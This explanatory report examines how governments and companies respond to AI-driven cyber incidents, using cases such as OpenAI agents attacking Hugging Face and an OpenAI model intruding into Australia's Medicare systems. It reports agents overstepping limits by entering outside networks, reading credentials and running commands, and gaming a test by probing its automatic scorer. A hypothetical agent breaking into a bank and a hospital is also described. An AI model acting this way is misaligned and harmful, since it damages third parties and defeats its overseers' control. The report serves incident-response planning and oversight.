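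A fuller explanation did not come until 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In July both companies had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

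Their investigation is the closest thing to an outside check on the case, but it does not cover the response. OpenAI chose the period they examined, which ended on 13 July, and excluded its own investigation process from the scope. It could also remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators said they had noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. The dates of OpenAI's internal alerts therefore rest largely on its own account. The dates of its contact with Hugging Face are more reliable, because Hugging Face could have disputed them.

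### The Medicare portal and the Australian hearing

The Medicare case began in June 2026, when an OpenAI model in an internal training and testing environment was looking for figures on public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it had difficulty finding them, it entered non-public areas of a government system, ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved some files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached medical records or data about individual patients.

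OpenAI learnt of the access in August, during a review of training incidents that followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The sources don't give the exact date of the discovery in August, so OpenAI knew for between 10 and 40 days before it told the government. It had already taken 44 to 74 days to notice the access. Even if OpenAI had reported the intrusion immediately, Australia would have learnt of it at least six weeks after it happened.

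On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He apologised and said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

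Committee members also asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers. Kwon replied that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A message to a general inbox may eventually reach the right engineer, but it does little to alert a government that other agencies may have the same problem. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia.

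Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Hugging Face had found its intruder itself, after the intruder had taken thousands of actions and stolen many credentials. The Medicare agent left a smaller trace, and the victim appears to have depended entirely on OpenAI, which caused the harm, to learn of the breach.

A later case suggests that much of the delay was avoidable. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this had allowed the company to warn the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is one case, and the company reporting it was under pressure to show improvement. If OpenAI had detected the Medicare access as quickly, it would have known by 20 June that a model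 in its test environment could enter outside systems. That was three weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

More old incidents may still be found. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and Information Age reported that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents took unintended actions. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. If it finds an incident from November 2025, the victim will learn of it almost a year after it happened.

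### Cases from Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's handling of the spying campaign is the clearest example of a developer detecting an attack while it was still under way. The company noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. It could see the hackers' requests and cut them off because they were customers of its own service. It could have done neither if they had been running a freely available model on their own computers. The public learnt of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

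The company was slower to disclose the breaches in its own security tests. According to Anadolu Agency, it announced them on 30 July 2026, and they involved three organisations and tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier. Anthropic told the Australian committee that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it searched hundreds of millions of records of its models' activity for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

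The Mitiga co-founder's count of disclosed cases also includes Meta and Google, but it does not record how long each case took to notice or contain. The Meta and Google cases may not have followed OpenAI's or Anthropic's timetable.

### What public authorities did

In their July statements on the attack, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI credited a public authority with detecting it, stopping it or finding its source. Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies by 16 July, but did not name them. Forlini could not find out whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, which declined to comment. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI mentions lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies, but no government body.

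The authorities may have done more in private, since the FBI would normally have kept quiet about any investigation it opened in those first days. But two companies did the visible work of containing the attack and identifying its source. They happened to have a business relationship and were willing to compare evidence. On 3 August the security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face could not have told the government whether the attack came from OpenAI's model or a Chinese company's.

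Anthropic said that it had coordinated with authorities over the spying campaign, but that it had detected the campaign and banned the accounts itself.

Australia's government has taken the most visible action. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breaches in late September and raised the Medicare case at the United Nations General Assembly. His government set up a taskforce to investigate, began a review of its computer systems and security, and is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law. It is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. Officials received the email on 10 September, 12 weeks too late to interrupt the intrusion, but they could still investigate it and look for similar ones.

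## How do speed, attribution and geography change the response?

Earlier notice would have helped both Hugging Face and the Australian government. In some attacks, though, an AI system could finish its damage before a government team arrives, even if the attack is reported instantly. Responders may also not know whose system is attacking, and calls for help may come from many places at once.

### Five stages of the response gap

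The response gap, the delay before the first effective action, has up to five stages:

- **Detection:** a person or a monitoring tool notices that something is wrong.
- **Recognition:** responders realise that an AI system is involved.
- **Decision:** they choose what to do about it.
- **Authorisation:** somebody with the power to approve that choice does so.
- **Action:** they carry it out, for example by disconnecting a network.

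At a chemical leak, the first fire officer can get through all five stages in minutes. People are coughing, the tank car carries a hazard label, and the officer already has the authority to order an evacuation. An AI incident can stall at any stage, and recognition is often the hardest.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took services offline. The following Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity pointed to AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack on its own. Officials may have known more, but publicly they inferred the use of AI from how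 the attack looked.

People can also suspect AI where there is none. In mid-November, a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at several large banks occurred within days of each other, just after the FBI had warned about an AI hacking tool. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence linked the outages to the tool, although the full causes of some remained unclear.

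It is useful for responders to know that an AI agent is involved, because an agent can work all night and on many targets at once, and because its developer may be able to stop it. But responders can disconnect a failing system without knowing this, and a plan that requires them to identify AI involvement before taking any action wastes time.

### How fast AI systems complete network attacks

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that lets AI models attack simulated networks. On 1 December 2026 it published results for its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The model must gain administrator control of the research systems without being given a password or a planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports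 that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The times and costs are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the number of runs is from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

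Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. The network was small, with no cloud services, and its software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers separate tests, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

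Real attacks could also be faster than those in the test. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. The NCSC added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

An easier AISI simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, which indicates its difficulty but not how fast a model would work. In May 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The second result matters more for public safety because control systems run machinery such as pumps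 and generators.

Some real intrusions have been faster than the Zero Energy runs. ARTEX, the tool in the FBI's November warning, is free software that connects to an AI model and directs it through the stages of a break-in. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reported that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. These were faster than average, and the attacker still has to steal or destroy something after getting in. A watchful security team could notice a 15-hour attack while it is under way, but may not see a three-hour attack on a Saturday night until it is over.

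### A one-hour attack and a six-hour team

Suppose an AI agent starts locking a hospital group's 60 servers at 02:00, one a minute. It will finish by 03:00, but a national response team needs six hours to reach the site. This is a deliberately hard case, because all the complete attacks above took longer than an hour. It could arise if the attacker had broken in days earlier and used AI to speed up the last, destructive stage.

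| Stage | Approval sought during the attack | Approval given beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 02:10, monitoring tool raises an alert | 02:10, the same alert |
| Recognition | 02:20, analyst suspects an AI agent | Later, since the first action does not depend on it |
| Decision | 02:30, analyst wants to disconnect the network | 02:15, analyst applies a written rule |
| Authorisation | 03:05, a senior manager agrees by telephone | Already in place |
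| Action | 03:10, network disconnected | 02:20, network disconnected |
| Servers locked | 60 | 20 |
| National team on site | 08:30, if called at 02:30 | 08:20, if called at 02:20 |

The advance approval, which lets the night analyst disconnect the network, saves 40 servers. The national team saves none in either case, because even if somebody had called it at 02:00, it would have arrived five hours after the agent finished. A faster helicopter would make little difference. The team would restore the servers and investigate.

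The steps that need approval beforehand are therefore those that can limit the damage within the hour:

- disconnecting affected systems and switching to paper or manual control;
- cancelling passwords and access keys that the attacker may hold;
- suspending an AI agent or a customer's account, which only the company running the service can usually do;
- letting outside specialists see the logs and connect remotely;
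- warning other organisations that use the same software.

The team's dispatch should also be approved in advance, since any time spent on paperwork adds to the six hours. Public accusations and criminal charges can come later.

The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a guide for company lawyers, recommends shutdown controls that managers have approved in advance and some automatic containment, but also human judgement for high-impact decisions. These recommendations can conflict in a hospital, where disconnecting the network is itself a high-impact decision because it may delay treatment. If the analyst disconnects the network and the 02:10 alert turns out to be a faulty sensor, the disconnection will have caused the only harm.

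Electricity companies have faced the same trade-off for decades. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, without human approval. In the North American blackout of August 2003, some relays also disconnected lines that were overloaded but undamaged, which helped the outage spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. Advance approval needs limits for the same reason. The hospital group could let the analyst disconnect the records system for two hours but leave the decision to disconnect the intensive-care network to a doctor.

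Approval inside one organisation is not enough if its supplier or the government has a different plan. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file "if-then" plans with a public authority. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then find, for example, that two organisations each expected the other to switch off an agent. Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist, since firm triggers reduce their freedom and false alarms are costly. The registry of plans is only a proposal, so nobody knows whether it would save time in a real incident.

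### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Governments can prepare to disconnect a network without knowing who is attacking it, but they cannot prepare a single response that suits every possible attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with a different group of 11 to 14 players each time. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts.

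Players took the parts of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns:

1. A huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible.
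2. A week later, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown.

In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected author | Preferred response | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
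| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Urgently needed partner |

The players considered these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely on shutting down networks. A wrong guess about the culprit could therefore do lasting damage. If Washington blamed China for the actions of an uncontrolled agent, it would antagonise the country whose help it most needed.

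Delay was also risky. In every run players worried about further attacks, and they said that uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

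The players doubted that the government could carry out such a shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted faster analysis of AI models, shutdown plans agreed with companies, and backups for essential services. In the second turn every group tried to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

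The exercise is good evidence of how experienced people would reason about an unknown attacker, but weaker evidence of how a response would go. RAND revealed the culprit to the players in the second turn, so the exercise did not test whether investigators could identify it within a week. The players discussed the scenario but did not operate real systems. RAND also deliberately built the scenario around loss of control, which probably made the players pay more attention to the possibility of an uncontrolled agent than they would in a real cyberattack.

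### Which actions need attribution

Tools such as ARTEX make the players' problem more realistic. The FBI says that ARTEX works with models from both American and Chinese companies, and that attackers most often choose those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because they are cheap and rarely refuse requests. Criminals and states both use the tool, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026). Its developer is reportedly a Chinese security engineer, who denies responsibility for its misuse. Investigators who find ARTEX and a Chinese model in the logs therefore still know little about whether the attacker is the Chinese state, another state or a teenager elsewhere. The Legal 500 adds that AI-assisted attackers can tamper with the evidence.

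Attribution also has several levels. Responders may know which account an agent is using before they know which company runs it, and may know the company before they can tell whether anyone gave the agent the order. Different actions need different levels:

| Action | What responders have to know |
|---|---|
| Isolate systems | Which systems are behaving abnormally |
| Care for victims | Who has been harmed and what they need |
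| Restore services | How the attacker got in, and which backups are clean |
| Switch off an agent at its source | Which company or person runs it |
| Arrest a suspect | Who committed a crime, with evidence fit for a court |
| Protest to a state or impose sanctions | Which state is responsible, with enough confidence to persuade allies |
| Retaliate | Which state or group is responsible, with high confidence and a legal basis |

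The British benefits department responded without publicly naming an attacker. Pensions and benefits continued, and the department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Canada went further and restored a service. Its foreign ministry learnt on 25 November 2026 of a breach in the system that issues export permits, took the system offline and had it running again on 28 November. Officials blamed people using AI-enabled tools but did not identify them, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

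Restoring systems depends more on attribution than isolating them does. If responders restart the hospital's servers without closing the attacker's entry point, the agent can lock them again. Responders need to know the technical cause to prevent this, but they don't need to know which government, if any, was behind the attack.

### When the neighbours are busy too

Mutual aid depends on neighbours who can spare people. The retired US Army Special Forces officer George Franco argues in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that an AI-enabled attack could undermine mutual aid by causing crises in several regions at once. Communities would then have to rely more on themselves. His essay is an opinion piece and contains no estimate of how likely such an attack is, but events that autumn give the argument some support.

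The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October 2026. Canada discovered its breach on 25 November, a day before Britain detected the attack on its benefits department. Italy and Switzerland warned of AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure in the same week, and at the weekend Czechia took several public services offline after a cyberattack. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), Canada did not link its case to the European or British ones. Some of these cases may not have involved AI. Even unrelated attacks can keep specialists in several countries busy at the same time.

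A single breach can also reach many organisations. In one ARTEX campaign, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 downstream accounts, according to the FBI. Every organisation that uses the service then has to check its own systems, even if the attackers never entered them. Mutual aid can therefore fail before the helpers are attacked. For example, a hospital group with ten specialists may refuse to lend any of them because it fears being next.

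This does not prove that mutual aid failed in 2026, and Canada's three-day restoration suggests that a government can cope with at least a limited breach. The argument is much stronger for incidents with a common cause than for unrelated ones. For a software flaw, a distant hospital group with different software may be a better mutual-aid partner than a nearby one with the same system.

### Servers, victims and developers in different countries

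An AI incident can fall under several countries' laws, while an incident commander at a derailment works under one. The victim might be a hospital in Canada, the agent might run on rented servers in Germany, and the model's developer might be in California. Canadian officials can order the hospital to disconnect its network, but they have no power over the German hosting company and cannot make the developer hand over its logs. They have to ask the companies to cooperate or go through German and American authorities, which can take far longer than the attack.

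This separation follows from how people build and sell AI systems. Developers serve customers worldwide over the internet, and cloud companies put data centres where power, land and customers make them worthwhile. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the files needed to run it, and use it in another country. ARTEX is an example of this separation. Its developer is reportedly Chinese, it spread through an American code-sharing site, and it works with models from several companies. Attackers have used it to help steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

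Even a government test can cross these boundaries. AISI gave agents live internet access during an evaluation in which they had permission to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI counts 19 events in that evaluation. Two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. The tester was British, one of the developers was American, and an outside system that an agent reached could be in any country.

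A problem can continue even after the developer cooperates. The creator of ARTEX took down the original code on 8 October 2026, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Many server owners in many countries would have to act to close them. Victims can still block the attack at their own end, which is another reason to give them the authority to disconnect first.

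### What pandemics and blackouts already have in common with AI incidents

The contrast with mass-casualty emergencies is partly a contrast with a single kind, the explosion or chemical leak at a known place. Pandemics and large blackouts are also dispersed, and responders have long experience of both:

| | Chemical leak | Pandemic | Large blackout | AI-run cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of harm | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months | Seconds to hours | Minutes to days |
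| Area | One scene | Many countries, often in waves | A connected power grid | Wherever the targeted systems are |
| Early uncertainty | Which substance, and whether it was deliberate | Which pathogen, and where it began | Which fault, and whether it was deliberate | Whether AI is involved, whose it is, and whether anyone instructed it |
| Value of remote help | Mostly advice | Laboratory data and medical advice | Control-room support and advice | High while a safe connection exists |

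Mutual aid can work even in a nationwide emergency if places peak at different times. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, California lent 500 ventilators for use in harder-hit states because its own hospitals did not yet need them all. An AI attack may hit everyone in the same hour, but one that moves from target to target over weeks would leave time for similar lending. Mengesha also takes the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks, as a model for sharing early warnings about AI.

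Much digital help requires no travel. A specialist in another country can read the hospital's logs within minutes if the hospital has arranged access, and a single description of the attack can help thousands of organisations block it. A decontamination team, by contrast, can work at only one site at a time. Much of the work in the example therefore need not wait for the six-hour journey, although replacing damaged equipment must.

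Disconnecting the hospital's network to stop the agent can also shut out remote specialists, unless the hospital has a separate, secure connection for them. In one run of the RAND exercise, players expected the agents to have compromised much of the telephone and data network as well. In that case, local staff would need enough training to start work without remote help.

The response to an AI-assisted biological attack would still depend on the mass-casualty system. AISI found in 2025 that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as internet access alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Making and releasing a weapon would take much more than a protocol, but if somebody did it, doctors and public health laboratories would respond first, and they would need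 hospital beds, protective equipment and perhaps vaccines. Whether the attacker had used a chatbot would matter to investigators and to the company that could close the account, but it would not change how patients were treated.

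## Who leads in the United States, and with what powers?

At the derailment, one incident commander directed the work. An AI incident in the United States falls largely under the rules for cyber incidents, in which three federal agencies each lead one part of the response, the owner of the damaged systems leads another, and no one directs the whole response. The government also has few ways to make a private company take action, such as switching off an AI agent, in the first hours.

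### The division of work since 2016

In the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, President Obama gave each kind of work its own lead:

| Work | Lead | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help ("asset response") | CISA | Help victims protect and repair their systems, find others at risk |
| Investigation ("threat response") | Justice Department, through the FBI | Collect evidence, establish who was responsible, link related incidents, disrupt the attacker |
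| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analyse the threat and share intelligence about it |
| The victim's own response | The owner of the affected systems | Keep operating, restore services, inform customers, meet legal duties |

In 2016, Obama assigned the technical help to a centre in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA took over the job after Congress created the agency in 2018.

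Federal agencies normally let a private victim decide when to tell its customers and the public. A federal agency that suffers an incident leads its own recovery. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), that agency also decides when to restart a damaged system, even if the outage affects the public. Other agencies send it a written recommendation. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are responsible for their own networks.

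Under the annex, agencies also had to keep enough standing capacity for their roles and prepare procedures for adding leaders, staff and office space when an incident exceeds that capacity. The annex set no staffing numbers.

### The status of the 2024 draft plan

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how agencies carry out the directive. The original version, from 2016, is older than CISA. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the draft replacement, adds lists of the decisions officials will face and who makes each one. For example, senior officials from the main agencies would grade an incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council would settle any disagreement. CISA would decide whether to bring companies together through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing partnership with industry. The draft is voluntary for everyone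 outside the federal government.

The government does not appear to have adopted the draft update to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. CISA extended the comment deadline from 15 January to 14 February 2025. According to CISA's *New and Noteworthy An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a planning team from 60 organisations was then to discuss the final changes before the draft moved on to federal approval. In August 2025 the plan's official web page, CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only the draft and the 2016 version. On 28 November 2026 the Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Newsweek article, still called the update a draft.

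This evidence is indirect, but a plan written for companies and states would be of little use if the government had approved it without announcing it. The delay has not changed who leads, because both versions take their lead agencies from PPD-41. But it means the official plan does not cover newer arrangements such as the Collaborative, which dates from 2021.

### The Cyber Unified Coordination Group

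Two committees connect the lead agencies. The Cyber Response Group, which a White House official chairs, sets policy and settles disputes. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group manages the operation. It exists only during a significant incident, and officials can form it in these ways:

- The Cyber Response Group or a senior committee of the National Security Council directs it to form.
- Two or more agencies that normally attend the Cyber Response Group request it.
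- It has to form if the incident hits a company on a Homeland Security list of infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

The coordination group normally includes the three federal leads and the agencies responsible for the affected sectors, such as the Treasury for banks and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for hospitals. It can add states, companies and foreign governments. Members agree on priorities, share information and coordinate what they tell the public. Each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. If an incident also causes physical damage, the group joins the body managing that damage under the National Response Framework.

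Officials formed a coordination group in December 2020, after discovering that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in software from the company SolarWinds. In March 2021, after hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers, officials formed another group and invited private companies to take part. Both incidents had a foreign state behind them, so there was substantial work for investigators and intelligence officers.

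### A runaway agent, a bank and a hospital

Suppose a software company in Ohio runs an AI agent that matches invoices and payments for business customers. Late one Friday, while trying to resolve a mismatch, the agent finds stored passwords and uses them to enter the networks of a regional bank and of a hospital in another state. It overwrites some of the bank's payment records and locks staff out of the hospital's medication records. Nobody told it to do this, and no criminal or foreign state is involved.

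PPD-41 applies because its definition of a cyber incident covers any event on a computer network that endangers systems or the information in them, even without an attacker. The incident also reaches Level 3, and so counts as "significant", if the two intrusions together are likely to do demonstrable harm, but someone must first notice that they are related.

On Saturday morning the bank and the hospital each see what looks like an ordinary break-in. The bank must notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of deciding that the incident is serious enough to report. The hospital can tell CISA but does not have to. A 2022 law will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the rule implementing it was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).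 CISA's new form should make it easier to link separate reports, but the categories MeriTalk mentions, such as malware, hacking and insider threats, fit an attack by people better than they fit an AI agent acting without instruction.

If CISA does make the connection, officials still have to decide whether to form a coordination group. A regional bank and one hospital are unlikely to be on the list that makes a group compulsory, but CISA and the Treasury could request one together. HHS is not a usual member of the Cyber Response Group, so it might need an invitation to the White House discussion, though it would belong to the coordination group once one was formed.

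The work would then fall as follows:

| Task | Who has it | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the bank's and hospital's systems | Their owners, with CISA's help if they want it | Nothing unusual |
| Care for patients | The hospital, the state and HHS | A separate process from the cyber plan |
| Find other victims | The FBI and CISA | They need the Ohio company's logs |
| Obtain the logs | The FBI, if it suspects a crime | Without a suspected crime, the company may have to volunteer them |
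| Stop the agent | The Ohio company | No federal agency has a clear power to order it |
| Learn why the agent did it | Nobody by name | The company and NIST's AI specialists have the relevant skills |

The FBI would begin investigating because on Saturday morning nobody could rule out a hacker. But a search warrant requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime, and the federal hacking law mainly covers people who act knowingly or intentionally. If the FBI concludes on Sunday that nobody meant any harm, it loses its strongest means of getting the logs. Other victims may still not know that the agent has entered their networks. The intelligence director's office would have little to add without a foreign connection.

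The largest gap concerns the Ohio company, which has the logs and can shut off its agent. PPD-41 covers helping victims and pursuing attackers, and the company is neither. The company would probably cooperate anyway, if only because its lawyers would want to limit the damage. But the gap would matter if nobody there answered the phone on Saturday, or if the company doubted that its agent was responsible.

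The agencies might also disagree. For example, the Treasury might want the company to shut down its entire service before banks open on Monday, while HHS objects because 40 hospitals use the service to order supplies. The coordination group cannot overrule either department. If its members fail to agree, the dispute goes to the Cyber Response Group and, if necessary, to the senior committees of the National Security Council.

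### Whether CISA should be able to give orders

Andrew Faulhaber objects to this arrangement in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He imagines an attack in 2030 that cuts power, payments, telephones and flights at the same time. CISA would be the national coordinator, but it has no clear authority to direct other departments. He expects this weakness to become more obvious if the attack also disrupts digital communications, because agencies that must rely on persuasion need a way to reach each other.

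Faulhaber wants a lead organisation with more authority, such as CISA, and an operations centre where staff from CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and state and local government would work in person. He says recent, smaller cyberattacks exposed poor coordination between agencies, but he does not name the attacks or show that a stronger CISA would have handled them better.

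There is a reasonable case for leaving CISA as a coordinator. Congress gave powers and money to individual departments, so the President could not transfer them to CISA by directive. CISA also knows less about banks than the Treasury does and less about hospitals than HHS. If it were in charge in the dispute over the Ohio company, it would have to choose between payments and medical supplies without being expert in either. The FBI has to protect evidence and decide whom to investigate without direction from an agency whose main job is helping victims. The unified command at a derailment similarly leaves each agency with its own authority.

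Authority over departments would also do little in the first hour of a fast attack, when only the victims and the company running the agent can limit the damage. The objection is stronger for an incident that lasts several days and affects several sectors, because somebody has to decide whether to send scarce specialists to the power company or the hospitals. Referring each dispute to the White House could take hours. The operations centre is easier to justify because it would speed up agreement without changing anyone's legal powers.

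### The AI bodies of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in national security. Most of their provisions for AI companies are voluntary. The roles listed for the first four bodies in the table come from *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices.

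| Body | Work on AI | What it may order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps to run a classified test of models' hacking ability and a scheme for showing models to the government before release | Nothing new; existing powers include sanctions and the supervision of national banks |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | Nothing |
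| NSA, including its AI Security Center | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; works with willing companies on security | Security measures on classified and military networks |
| CISA | Helps to run the classified test; helps agencies, states and infrastructure operators obtain AI tools for defence | Security measures on federal civilian networks |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy and reviews incident reporting | Nothing that the White House has announced |

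The Treasury's role is the most surprising, as it had little to do with AI policy before 2026. Its clearinghouse works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software for flaws, check the findings and decide which patches should go out first. Hurried or badly timed patches can cause outages, which could give CISA and the Treasury a second emergency to manage. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, attributes recent failures at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies to patches for flaws that AI had found.

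CAISI has the government's most relevant experience of testing advanced models. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The paper recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the government and giving it enough money for the job. It argued that technical expertise was concentrated in a few companies and that the government needed its own. It also called for AI companies to help CISA update its incident playbooks and join regular exercises.

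The June order instead gave NIST only a consulting role in the classified test and the voluntary scheme, and let the NSA decide which models they cover. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. During an incident, the choice of agency affects who can explain an AI agent's behaviour to a hospital. The NSA has more cyber specialists, but much of its work is secret, while CAISI already deals openly with civilian companies. Egan and colleagues did not propose letting CAISI shut down a model, so the Ohio company would still control its agent even under their proposal.

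Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The other named leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the force as a coordinator rather than a conventional regulator. It will consult infrastructure operators, AI companies, consumers and religious groups, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

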